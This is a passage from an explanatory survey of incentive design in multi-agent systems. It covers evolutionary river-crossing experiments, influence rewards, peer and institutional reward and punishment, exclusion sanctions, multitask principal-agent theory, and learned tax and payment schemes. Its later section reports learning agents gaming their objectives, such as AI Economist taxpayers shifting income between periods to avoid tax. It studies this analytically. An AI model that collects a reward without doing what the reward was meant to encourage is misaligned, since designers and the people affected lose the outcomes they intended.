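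A later study removes that problem. Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments*, ran both versions for 500,000 generations, with somewhat larger networks. The best score changed 12.5 times on average when agents were alone and 174 times when they were together. A few very unstable runs inflate the averages, but the medians, 4 and 35, also differ widely.

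Low volatility isn't necessarily good. An agent that never learns to build a bridge can score a steady 0.5 for an entire run, while one that learns to build must show at least one change. This matters because failure was common. The mean and variance of the final scores in the earlier set of 100 solo runs imply that only 23 agents reached the goal and the other 77 finished on 0.5. (The ten agents in the pairing experiments were therefore an unusually capable group.)

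### Acting like everyone else

To reduce volatility, Barnes and colleagues borrowed the sociological idea of traditional action, which is doing something because it is the custom, whether or not it is the best way to reach a goal. In their version, each generation's new agent has a 10% chance of having every connection in its network set to the median value in its own population of 25. Otherwise it is the usual offspring of the two better performers. The median serves as the custom, and the partner across the river does not contribute to it.

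In shared worlds, traditional action lowered the average number of score changes from 150 to 64, the average total change from 38 to 27, and the average standard deviation from 0.059 to 0.042. Average fitness was almost the same, at 0.68 without traditional action and 0.67 with it.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak. Barnes and colleagues report significant reductions in the standard deviation and in the number of changes, but the second result depends on a test for a difference in one direction only. With a two-sided test, only the standard deviation differs significantly (p = 0.046), and that result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. Some of the reduction may also come from agents that were stuck. The median scores imply that exactly half the agents in shared worlds reached their goal without traditional action, and fewer than half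 did with it.

Adding a random agent instead of an average one led all 100 agents to reach the goal and raised average fitness in shared worlds to 0.87. But the best score now changed more than 4,500 times on average, and at least half the agents ended up using a bridge their partner had built.

Traditional action didn't stop agents from relying on each other. In one pair, Agent C relied on the bridge that Agent J built. When J lost the ability to build, both agents fell to 0.5 for around 100,000 generations. This didn't happen when the same pair evolved without traditional action.

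### Agents that can switch behaviour

Behavioural plasticity is the ability to change behaviour quickly and reversibly when circumstances change. In Barnes and colleagues' version, evolution can turn some neurons into switches. A switch neuron works normally when the sum of its inputs is zero or more, and outputs nothing when the sum is negative. This lets an agent suppress part of its network in one situation and use it in another, without overwriting what evolution has stored there.

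| | Ordinary agents reaching goal | Plastic agents reaching goal | Median score changes, ordinary | Median score changes, plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37% | 77% | 4 | 10 |
| Together | 68% | 94% | 35 | 134 |
| Alone first, then together | 73% | 99% | 32.5 | 228 |

In every setting, plastic agents reached the goal more often but had less stable scores. (The volatility figures in the last row cover twice as many generations as the others.) When both agents can switch behaviour, each is a less predictable environment for the other. The researchers remark that one might have expected plastic agents to have more stable scores, since an agent that can adapt to a changing environment could in principle cancel out some of the change.

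Of the plastic agents that evolved together, 44% built a whole bridge themselves and 50% used their partner's. Of those that evolved alone, 77% built one. Sharing the world therefore raised the proportion that reached the goal by 17 percentage points but lowered the proportion that built a bridge by 33. Some of the agents that used their partner's bridge may still have been able to build one, but we can't use the fitness score to tell them apart from those that had lost the ability.

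### Changing the partner instead of the reward

If a partner's behaviour determines what the fitness function rewards, a designer should be able to change what evolves by changing only the partner. Barnes (2021), in *Interference and Volatility in Evolutionary Agent-Based Systems*, her doctoral thesis, tried this. Some agents evolved alongside one partner throughout, as before, while others met a random partner in each generation. In a further version, each generation tested the agents once alone and once with a random partner, and added the two scores. These are the results for plastic agents when another agent was present:

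| | Built alone (0.7) | Shared the work (0.9) | Used the other's bridge (1.0) | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout | 44% | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| Random partners | 3% | 59% | 24% | 14% |
| Random partners, plus a solo test | 10% | 57% | 0% | 33% |

Waiting for a bridge works if the same partner always builds one, but is risky if the next partner may not. Far more agents shared the work when their partners were chosen at random. When the solo test was added to random pairing, no agent relied entirely on the other, and 77% built their own bridge in the test.

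An agent can share the work without detecting its partner. If it keeps placing stones until it can cross, it will place two when alone and only one when another agent has already placed the other.

The shift towards sharing may be less general than it looks. Barnes used the same sequence of random partners in all 100 runs, so the final scores could partly reflect whichever partner came last. A harder version of the experiment, which tested each agent with two different random partners in every generation, supports this suspicion. With one partner, 68% of plastic agents shared the work and 12% built alone, while with the other, 23% shared and 63% built alone. The agents and their networks were the same in both cases, so a test with a single partner would have misrepresented what they had learned.

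The thesis also qualifies the earlier trade-off. Barnes reports that in highly variable environments, plastic agents reached their goals more often and with less volatility. *Overcoming Dynamicity with Plasticity* (Barnes, Ekárt and colleagues, 2022) adds that the fitness advantage of plastic agents grew as the environment became more variable. Whether plasticity makes evolution less stable therefore seems to depend on how much the environment changes anyway.

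More recent theory suggests that random variation in payoffs can change the outcome of a game even if the average payoffs stay the same. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) extends evolutionary game theory to payoffs that vary randomly over time. In the usual model of the Snowdrift Game, a population settles on one stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With random variation in the payoffs, it can instead have two stable outcomes, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. A designer who relies on average payoffs could therefore predict the wrong behaviour, even if those averages are correct.

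### Rewarding influence over others

In the River Crossing Dilemma, agents affect each other only by accident. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents to affect each other. Agent $k$'s reward was

$$r_k = \alpha e_k + \beta c_k$$

$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\,\|\,p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

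Here $e_k$ is the ordinary reward from the environment, $c_k$ is the influence reward, and α and β set their weights. The first probability describes what agent $j$ is likely to do in its situation $s_j$, given the action $a_k$ that agent $k$ took. The second averages this over all the actions $k$ might have taken. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they are identical.

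For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to move or stand still, and its neighbour goes north 90% of the time if it moves and 10% of the time if it stands still. Overall, the neighbour goes north half the time, so either action earns an influence reward of about 0.37. If the neighbour ignored the agent's action, the reward would fall to zero. The influence reward depends on how other agents respond, whereas the envy and guilt penalties in the apple games depended on what other agents earned.

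Jaques and colleagues tested a reward for influencing other agents' actions in the same two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, groups with the influence reward earned more in total than ordinary learners. In one Cleanup run, the influence-seeking agent learned to walk only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so its neighbours could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view. It wasn't rewarded for passing on this information, but doing so gave it influence and helped the others. In a separate test, an agent with the influence reward freed a trapped partner in 88% of trajectories, another helpful side effect. A trapped agent can do little, so freeing it gave the other agent more behaviour to influence.

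The formula doesn't require the influence to be helpful, and an agent that blocks its neighbour's path also changes what the neighbour does. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, and that the result may depend on the environment and on the balance between α and β. They expect fewer problems when influence works only through messages, because listeners that seek only the ordinary reward can ignore a message that doesn't help them. Their curves show the best settings they found, each with five random starts, so the experiments are better evidence of what the reward can achieve than of how often it would go wrong with careless tuning.

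The mix of motives in a group also affects what agents learn. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each learning agent a preferred balance between its own reward and everyone else's, and penalised it for departing from that balance. Agents that trained in groups with varied preferences tended to learn policies that worked better and in a wider range of situations than those learned in uniform groups. As with the random river-crossing partners, agents that trained with more varied company had less opportunity to specialise in one kind of neighbour.

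### How far small grid worlds carry over

The percentages in these experiments come from particular grids, networks and training methods, and there is no reason to expect the same figures elsewhere. The River Crossing experiments use one fixed map and at most two agents, and the plasticity study analyses only the agent that starts in the top left corner and moves first. Barnes and colleagues warn that the effects of interference could change drastically with the task, the environment and the number of agents.

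The agents' inability to perceive each other has some basis in practice. The same researchers point out that designers of real systems often don't know in advance which other systems will be running alongside theirs. But many real agents can observe their neighbours or communicate with them, and it isn't obvious how that would affect the results. Two agents that could see each other might agree to place one stone each, or they might both wait on the bank for the other to start.

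The argument from the payoffs generalises much better than the numbers do, because it requires only a task in which one agent's work can replace another's. Small simulated worlds are useful for working out such mechanisms. *Evolutionary Agent Based Models via Principled Simplification* examines, using the River Crossing Task, when a simpler version of a simulation helps explain how its agents behave.

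The payoffs also give some idea of what would happen in a larger group. Ten agents on the same river would still need only one bridge. If every agent settled on a definite best reply to the others, one or two would place the stones and the rest would place none and score 1.0. Average fitness would be at least 0.97, higher than any pair can achieve, but the group would depend on the one or two agents that could still build.

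## Can an incentive raise cooperation and leave the group worse off?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a reward of 1.1 for cooperating turned two defectors into two cooperators. Each cooperator receives 2.1 in total, 1 from the game and 1.1 from the reward. If supplying each reward uses up more than 2.1 of the group's payoff, the group would have been better off with two defectors and no reward.

Han and colleagues built their 2024 model to measure cooperation and social welfare separately. It covers peer incentives, which one agent gives another at its own expense, and institutional incentives, which a central body funds from its own budget. Social welfare is the total payoff of all agents minus the cost of the incentives.

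### From copying to welfare

The players are the 50 imitators described earlier, who copy each other using a formula called the Fermi rule. Each player earns its strategy's average payoff against the others.

Because of mutation, the population never settles for good. Even if everyone cooperates, a defector will eventually appear and may spread. But over a long run, the population spends a predictable share of its time in each state, where a state is the number of players using each strategy. With only cooperators and defectors there are 51 states, from no cooperators to 50. Long-run welfare is then

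$$W = \sum_s p_s\,(P_s - C_s)$$

where $p_s$ is the share of time the population spends in state $s$, $P_s$ is the players' total payoff in that state, and $C_s$ is what the institution spends there. With peer incentives $C_s$ is zero, because the players have already paid out of their own payoffs. Long-run cooperation is the average share of cooperators, weighted by the same $p_s$. It leaves out what the incentives cost.

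### Punishing a peer and rewarding one

A social punisher cooperates, and also pays to reduce the payoff of any defector it meets. A social rewarder cooperates, and also pays to raise the payoff of any cooperator it meets. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, put both types into one population with plain cooperators and defectors. If punishing and rewarding each cost 1 and have an impact of 3, and the other payoffs are the same as before, the player on the left gets:

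| | Cooperator | Defector | Punisher | Rewarder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Defector | 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Punisher | 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rewarder | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher gets −2 and the defector gets −1, a total of −3. Two defectors get a total of 0. The first pair is worse off even though it has more cooperation, since the punisher cooperates. Two rewarders get 3 each, the best result for any pair in the table.

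Han and colleagues compared peer punishment with peer reward over a range of costs and impacts. Punishment usually produced more cooperation but less welfare, so a designer who ranked the two by cooperation alone would usually pick the one that leaves the group worse off. *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* (Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer, 2016) provides some support for this from people in a foraging society. Punishment raised cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when players could gain a reputation and nobody could punish.

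The model is kind to punishment in one respect, since its punishers never punish cooperators, and people sometimes do.

### What if a reward is only a transfer?

The table also strongly favours reward, because a player gives up 1 and someone else receives 3. This ratio is plausible for some rewards, such as an hour's help from a neighbour who is an electrician, but not for money.

Suppose instead that a reward takes 1 from the giver and gives the recipient 1. Two rewarders now get 1 each, the same as two plain cooperators, so everything they earned above 1 came from the assumption that a reward gives more than it takes. Under that assumption, rewarding was in effect a second and more profitable opportunity to cooperate, since each player gave up 1 so that the other could have 3. Punishers have no such opportunity, and the best they can do is never need to punish, which leaves them with 1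 each.

A pure transfer between peers also stops working as an incentive. A lone defector among rewarders gets 2, while the rewarders get 1 − 1 + δ = δ from each other, where δ is the impact of the incentive. Rewarders therefore do better than the defector only if δ is above 2. Punishers do better than a lone defector if δ is above 1, because the defector gets 2 − δ and they get 1.

Reward's remaining advantage is that it doesn't destroy payoffs. A pure transfer leaves a pair's total payoff unchanged, while a punishment with a cost of 1 to the punisher and an impact of 3 on the target lowers it by 4. Each use of reward is therefore less wasteful, but if rewards are pure transfers, a population of rewarders can't achieve higher welfare than one that cooperates without incentives. Comparisons that give reward and punishment the same cost and impact are not quite fair, because a higher impact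 makes each reward more valuable to the group and each punishment more destructive.

### Who pays for the punishing?

Punishing defectors benefits the group, including players who don't help to punish. Defectors are first-order free-riders, and players who cooperate but leave others to give up some of their payoff to punish defectors are second-order free-riders. The same problem arises with rewards.

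Nguyen and colleagues' payoff equations give the size of the problem. If $y$ is the share of defectors, and $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_R$ are the costs of punishing and rewarding, then

$$\Pi_{\text{punisher}} = \Pi_{\text{cooperator}} - \varepsilon_P\, y$$

$$\Pi_{\text{rewarder}} = \Pi_{\text{cooperator}} - \varepsilon_R\,(1-y)$$

Punishers and rewarders can never earn more than plain cooperators. With 20% defectors and costs of 1, punishers earn 0.2 less than plain cooperators and rewarders earn 0.8 less. As defectors disappear, the punishers' disadvantage shrinks to zero because there is nobody left to punish, while the rewarders' grows to 1 because they have to reward everyone.

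Punishers still aren't safe. When nobody defects, they earn the same as plain cooperators, so imitation neither favours nor protects them and their numbers drift. This matters because defectors earn more than plain cooperators by

$$1 - 3(z + w)$$

where $z$ and $w$ are the shares of punishers and rewarders, and both impacts are 3. Once fewer than a third of the players are enforcers of either type, defecting pays better than plain cooperating. A population could cooperate fully for a long time while its punishers quietly dwindled, and a designer watching the level of cooperation would see no change until defectors took hold. When rewarders give way to plain cooperators, cooperation again stays at 100%, but the payoff per player falls from 3 to 1.

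Second-order free-riding probably also explains much of why punishment produces more cooperation than reward. In a population of only defectors and one type of enforcer, either enforcer does worse than defectors when it is rare and, with an impact of 3, better when it is common. Averaged over every possible mix, punishers and rewarders both do as well as defectors at the same impact, which is 3 if the cost is 1. The difference is that plain cooperators steadily replace rewarders, but replace punishers only by chance once defectors are gone.

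Nguyen and colleagues modelled a central institution that can reward or punish any combination of the four types of player, both in a well-mixed population (where anyone can meet anyone) and on a grid where players meet only their neighbours. Rewarding punishers and rewarders raised both cooperation and welfare substantially, while subsidising plain cooperators had little effect. The payoff equations suggest this is because, with 20% defectors, a subsidy of 0.2 to punishers closes the payoff gap between them and plain cooperators, whereas a subsidy to plain cooperators widens it.

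Fining those who punished or rewarded their peers reduced both cooperation and welfare. An institution might impose such fines if it regarded peer punishment as vigilantism or peer reward as bribery. Only fines on defectors worked consistently.

In this model, the institution spends as much as it adds to a player's payoff, so its own rewards can't create welfare. But its subsidies can keep rewarders in the population, and rewarders create welfare whenever a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. The welfare gains from subsidising rewarders therefore depend on assuming that rewards can meet this condition.

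### When an institution pays everyone directly

An institution can also reward every cooperator or fine every defector directly, without relying on enforcers. Because the institution isn't a player, free-riders can't outcompete it. The group's resulting welfare depends on the institution's efficiency, which is how much a player's payoff changes for each unit the institution spends.

Han and colleagues found that welfare can peak at a moderate incentive strength, well below the strength at which cooperation peaks. With a reward efficiency of 0.7, welfare peaks at an impact of about 1.2, where only about half the players cooperate. With a punishment efficiency of 3, it peaks at an impact of about 1.6, where about 80% cooperate.

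At an efficiency of 0.7, the institution spends 1.71 to give a cooperator a reward of 1.2, so 0.51 is wasted. Each cooperator adds 1 to the group's total payoff in this game, so the net gain per cooperator is 0.49. Raising the reward's impact (the amount a cooperator receives) from 1.2 to 1.6 reduces that gain to 0.31 but increases the share of cooperators to about 80% of the population. The two effects nearly cancel, and welfare is about 0.24 per player at an impact of 1.2 and 0.25 at 1.6. These figures are too rough to locate the welfare peak, but it appears to be fairly flat.

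Beyond that, welfare falls a long way. At an impact of 2.33, the waste equals the benefit of cooperating. At an impact of 3, nearly everyone would cooperate, but the waste from each cooperator would exceed its contribution by 0.29, so the group would be better off with no institution and everyone defecting.

With punishment, the institution pays only when somebody defects. At an efficiency of 3, a fine of 1.6 costs 0.53 to impose, and the group loses both amounts, or 2.13 per defector. A fine that stopped all defection would cost nothing, so a larger fine can lower welfare only if some players still defect, and mutation ensures that some do.

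All of this changes if the institution's reward is a pure transfer, with an efficiency of 1. Each cooperator then adds 1 to welfare however large the reward is. Welfare becomes simply the number of cooperators, and a stronger reward can't reduce it. With an efficiency above 1, the institution creates value every time it pays out, and the best policy is to hand out as much as possible. Real institutions don't have access to this, or not for long. The conflict between cooperation and welfare under institutional reward therefore depends on waste, such as administration, fraud, or payments to people who would have cooperated anyway. (The model's waste is only of the first sort, a fixed loss on every payment.)

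### How much is enough?

Two later papers by Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues analyse institutional incentives with formulas instead of simulations. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (December 2025) covers rewards. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (May 2026) extends the analysis to punishment and proves that the best incentive is either zero or close to a simple target.

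The target is the incentive that exactly cancels the gain from defecting. In a population of $N$ players where cooperating costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, its impact is

$$c + \frac{b}{N-1}$$

The payoffs used here correspond to $b$ = 2 and $c$ = 1, so with 50 players the target impact is 1.04, slightly above the two-player threshold of 1. An institution with a reward efficiency of 0.7 would have to spend 1.49 per cooperator to reach it.

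Whether to aim for the target or spend nothing depends on β, the intensity of selection. When β is low, players hardly respond to payoffs, so a wasteful reward costs money and changes little, and zero is best. In an example with 100 players and a reward efficiency of 0.8, the best reward stays at zero as β rises, then jumps to near the target once β passes a critical value. "Close to the target" is also a loose description when β is small, because the distance for rewards is of the order of 1/(*a*β), where *a* is the efficiency. With an efficiency of 0.7, this distance is about 14 at Han and colleagues' β of 0.1, which is too imprecise to be much use to a designer, and 0.14 at a β of 10.

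These papers measure welfare as the total the group earns in mixed states, starting from a single mutant in a uniform population and stopping when one strategy has taken over. Time spent with everyone cooperating is not counted, so this measure peaks at a certain reward even when the reward is a pure transfer, where the long-run average has no peak. With 100 players and very strong selection, measured welfare drops by about 40% when a pure transfer rises from exactly the target to just above it. This happens because cooperators now have an advantage and take over quickly, so the population leaves the mixed states sooner, and not because anyone has become poorer.

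For wasteful rewards, the main conclusion doesn't depend on this way of counting. Under strong selection, long-run cooperation jumps from almost no one to almost everyone when the payment reaches the target, and the institution wastes anything it pays beyond that.

The comparison between reward and punishment is less robust. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the two are equally efficient and have the same impact, reward gives higher welfare than punishment whenever efficiency is above a low threshold, about 0.1 for 50 players. They also find that the best amount of punishment is often zero. To get a case where punishment is useful, they chose a game in which the benefit of cooperating is 25 times its cost.

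But reward and punishment have different bills in different states. Here is the group's total welfare with 50 players, an efficiency of 0.7 for both incentives and an impact of 1.2:

| Cooperators | No incentive | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 | −106.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.1 | −47.9 |
| 49 | 49 | 23.8 | 46.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 24.3 | 50 |

Reward does less harm than punishment when there are 42 or fewer cooperators, and more harm when there are 43 or more. When everyone cooperates, punishment consumes nothing, while reward consumes half of what cooperation produces. The formulas leave out this state, so they are biased against punishment wherever punishment succeeds.

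Rewarding cooperators while they are scarce and fining defectors once cooperators are common can leave the group worse off than continuing to reward. The December 2025 paper describes an institution that switches between the two by choosing whichever costs it less. If rewards and fines were equally efficient, it would start fining as soon as cooperators were in the majority. At 26 cooperators, fining saves the institution a little money but leaves the group with a welfare of −43.9, compared with 12.6 under rewards. The institution's budget includes what it spends on a fine but not what the fined player loses.

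### Rewarding neighbours on a grid

In most real groups, people deal with some members far more than others, so Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a square grid. Each plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and then copies whichever neighbour scored highest. The institution uses one of two rules. Under the global rule, it pays every cooperator whenever the number of cooperators in the population is below a threshold. Under the local rule, it pays a cooperator only when too few of that player's neighbours cooperate.

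The global rule worked only with a threshold very close to the whole population, which means paying until almost everyone cooperates. The local rule could spread cooperation through the grid at lower cost. It pays cooperators with defectors around them and spends little on those deep inside a cooperative cluster.

Under the local rule with a threshold of three neighbours, the cheapest reward that kept cooperation above 90% was about 2.6 per cooperator, while the reward that gave the highest welfare was about 3.0. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that minimising cost and maximising welfare are different goals. The goals do differ, but the gap between the two rewards comes partly from the model's assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, the grid simulations treat rewards as pure transfers, so spending on them doesn't count against welfare, and the cheapest reward would match the one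 that maximises welfare only by chance.

In a broader review, *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should make welfare the main objective, because hidden costs often keep higher cooperation from producing higher welfare. The calculations above support this, but the definition of welfare needs as much scrutiny as that of cooperation. The same reward can look ideal or wasteful depending on whether the welfare total includes periods of full cooperation and whether a gift can be worth more than it costs.

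### When the only penalty is exclusion

Some groups cannot fine their members and can only exclude them. Exclusion also harms the group, because an excluded member contributes less. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues simulated a group that needs everyone's help to survive in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*.

Ninety agents climb out of a pit with 60 levels, and on each level they have to defeat an enemy. Each agent can attack, defend, or cower. Cowering restores a little health and stamina, but if too many agents cower, the enemy survives the round and strikes back at those who are fighting. The winners share swords, shields and potions, but there are never enough for everyone. The group votes on a rule for when each agent must fight, and elects a chair, who can exclude rule-breakers from the loot for a number of levels.

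Excluding an agent that cowers avoids giving weapons to one that won't use them, but it also leaves that agent unarmed and less useful if it later decides to fight. Blackledge and colleagues tried three ways of setting the length of exclusion and measured success by the average level the group reached over 30 runs.

When exclusions had a fixed length, the group got furthest with a length of four levels. Without exclusion, free-riders took equipment and wasted it. If exclusions lasted seven levels or more, too many agents were unarmed, and the group did about as badly as it did without exclusion. Long exclusions did less harm when a newly elected chair cancelled the previous chair's exclusions, since an agent excluded for seven levels might then serve only three.

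The second method adjusted the length of exclusion to the offender's health, adding a level for unusually healthy agents and removing one for unusually weak ones. This improved results when the starting length was too short, but long exclusions remained harmful.

Graduated exclusion starts at one level and adds another for each repeat offence, up to a maximum. Results improved as the maximum rose to five levels, then stayed about the same rather than falling. An agent has to serve exclusions of one to four levels before it faces one of five, and it can collect equipment in between. Blackledge and colleagues think that agents never reached the longer exclusions, which would explain why allowing them made no difference. Because the shorter exclusions come first, a graduated maximum of ten is also much milder than a fixed exclusion of ten, so comparing the two at the same number favours the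 graduated policy.

Because the researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, the results are better evidence about how exclusion distributes weapons than about whether it motivates anyone to fight. Agents that could learn might exploit the lenient first punishment.

Blackledge and colleagues call graduated exclusion the optimal strategy, but all three methods did equally well at a length of four levels, and the health-based method was better for short exclusions. Graduated exclusion is most useful to a designer who doesn't know the right length and may set it too high. Doubling its maximum from five levels to ten did no harm, whereas doubling a late fine that worked could cause violent swings in the resource model of Cao and colleagues.

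## How do agents earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage?

The agents in the pit followed hand-written rules, so they could not look for a way around the threat of exclusion. People and learning agents can, and they often find ways to collect a reward without doing much for whoever offers it. The simplest is to put more effort into whatever earns the reward and less into everything else, as Kerr's professors did with their publications. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this makes it better to offer no reward.

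### Paying for one task out of two

A homeowner who hires a contractor to renovate a house can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. Suppose the contractor has ten units of effort, puts $t_1$ into speed and $t_2$ into care, and produces a result worth $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$. An even split gives $\sqrt{25} = 5$. Putting all ten units into speed gives $\sqrt{0} = 0$, because fast work done without care is worthless.

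Now the homeowner adds a bonus for speed. In the model, how hard the contractor finds the job depends only on his total effort, so moving a unit from care to speed is no harder for him and earns him more. Even the smallest bonus therefore leads him to put all his effort into speed. He may also work harder, but 14 units of speed with no care are still worth 0. Under a flat fee he doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he follows the homeowner's instructions and the result is worth 5. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the flat fee is best in this situation even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

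The proof relies on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, which seems fair for most jobs. But a reinforcement learner has no reason to prefer careful work to standing still if nothing it does affects its reward. Its designer therefore can't use a flat fee and has to reward the result itself or find some measure of both tasks.

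The proof also depends on effort being perfectly interchangeable. If it weren't, the bonus might raise total effort to 14 units but move only part of it, leaving 11 on speed and 3 on care. The result would then be worth √33, or about 5.7. Even though care would have fallen from 5 units to 3, the result would be better than before, ignoring the extra effort and the cost of the bonus.

For the general case, where the agent does some of both tasks and the principal can measure only the first, Holmstrom and Milgrom give the best bonus per unit as

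$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and $C_{12}$ is how much more tiring each becomes when the agent does more of the other. $r$ is the agent's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement.

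Suppose there is no noise, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 1, and extra effort on either task is worth 1. The formula for the best bonus reduces to $1 - C_{12}$. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured task. If they compete and $C_{12}$ is 0.5, it falls to 0.5. If $C_{12}$ stays at 0.5 but extra effort on the unmeasured task is worth 3, the bonus becomes −0.5, so the principal should penalise the measured task even though it wants that task done.

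Weaker incentives are therefore better when a valuable task is hard to measure and competes for the same effort. Stronger ones are better when doing one task makes the other easier ($C_{12}$ of −0.5 gives a bonus of 1.5), or when something else already rewards the unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also gain from keeping the restaurant in good condition, so a strong incentive to sell is less likely to make them neglect it. Another remedy is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest.

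Agents can also raise the measure without doing anything useful. In 1989 a school in Greenville, South Carolina, caught a teacher who had given her pupils answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Simulated taxpayers have learned to do something similar, though without breaking any rule.

### Taxpayers that learn to pay less

A tax changes how much an agent keeps of each coin it earns, so it is a behavioural incentive even when its purpose is to redistribute income. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner that sets taxes alongside the agents that pay them.

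Four agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses in return for coins. They differ in skill, which determines how many coins they get for a house. Each agent's reward rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its labour. At the start of each of the ten tax periods in a run, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents. The planner can see what agents earn and own but not how skilled they are. Its reward depends on equality multiplied by productivity (the total income of all agents).

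When the planner changes a tax rate, the agents' rewards change, and the agents adapt in ways that alter the effects of the tax rates. To keep this from destabilising training, Zheng and colleagues first let the agents learn without taxes, then gradually raised the highest rate the planner could set from 10% to 100%.

The planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality multiplied by productivity than the next best system. That system used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxation. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In a follow-up with the same title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report an advantage over the Saez formula of about 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On a second measure, average utility with more weight on low earners,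 the advantage was about 8% with four agents and 2% with ten.

The agents with high incomes learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between periods of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 + 50 = 100. If it earns nothing in the first period and 200 in the second, it pays 50 + 10 = 60. If the two rates are swapped, the agent pays 20 with steady earnings and 60 with uneven earnings. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that agents shifted income under the Saez and planner taxes, which had lower rates on some high incomes, but not under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates only rise with income.

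The planner's reward counted equality and productivity, so tax avoidance affected it only by lowering one of them. Agents also avoided tax under the Saez formula, so the planner's advantage over the formula doesn't mean that its taxes were harder to avoid.

Raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins also reduced the earnings of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to reach that bracket. The most skilled builder bought less wood and stone from them, and prices fell. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. An ordinary statistical estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes gave 0.87 in this economy, but the formula produced the most welfare when Zheng and colleagues set the value to about 3. They attribute much of the difference to interactions between agents.

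They also tried one of the learned tax schedules on people, who played a version of the game online for money. The schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. But people often blocked each other from reaching resources, which the simulated agents had not learned to do. The experiment left out trading because no interface for it proved usable, so it couldn't test whether taxing rich players would hurt poor ones by changing prices.

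Newer planners often use language models, and their results against the Saez formula are mixed. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner did best of four tax systems, including Saez's. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language-model planner raised welfare by 93% over a US baseline, while a search over variations of a tax schedule raised it by 114%. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) returned to Zheng and colleagues' environment with a new planner and agents that kept learning, and also reports good results for equality times productivity. These scores don't show whether the newer taxes are harder to avoid, because welfare can rise even while agents avoid tax, as it did in the original simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists tax avoidance by skilled agents among the behaviours that emerged in the AI Economist.

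### Agents that learn to pay each other

Incentives can come from a planner, but agents can also reward each other. An agent offering a reward can try to get the other's help for as small a reward as possible.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, study this in a game called the Escape Room. In the smallest version, two agents start in the middle of a room with a lever on one side and a door on the other. The door opens only while one agent is at the lever. An agent loses 1 point for moving to the lever or to the closed door and gets 10 for reaching the open door, so the best total is 10 − 1 = 9. But the agent at the lever ends up with −1, and ordinary learners never learn to split the roles. They either both stay where they are or both head for the closed door.

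Any payment between 1 and 10 from the agent at the door to the agent at the lever would leave both better off than if they had stayed put. Giving agents an extra "pay" action and letting them learn when to use it worked only sometimes. Reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes many episodes.

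Yang and colleagues therefore give each agent an incentive function, separate from its policy. This is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment to each of them, between 0 and 2 in the Escape Room. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its ordinary reward plus the payments.
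3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own ordinary reward in the second episode, minus what it paid out in the first.

Leaving out what the payments cost, the adjustment in the last step follows

$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \eta_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial \hat{\theta}_j}{\partial \eta_i}\,\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \hat{\theta}_j}$$

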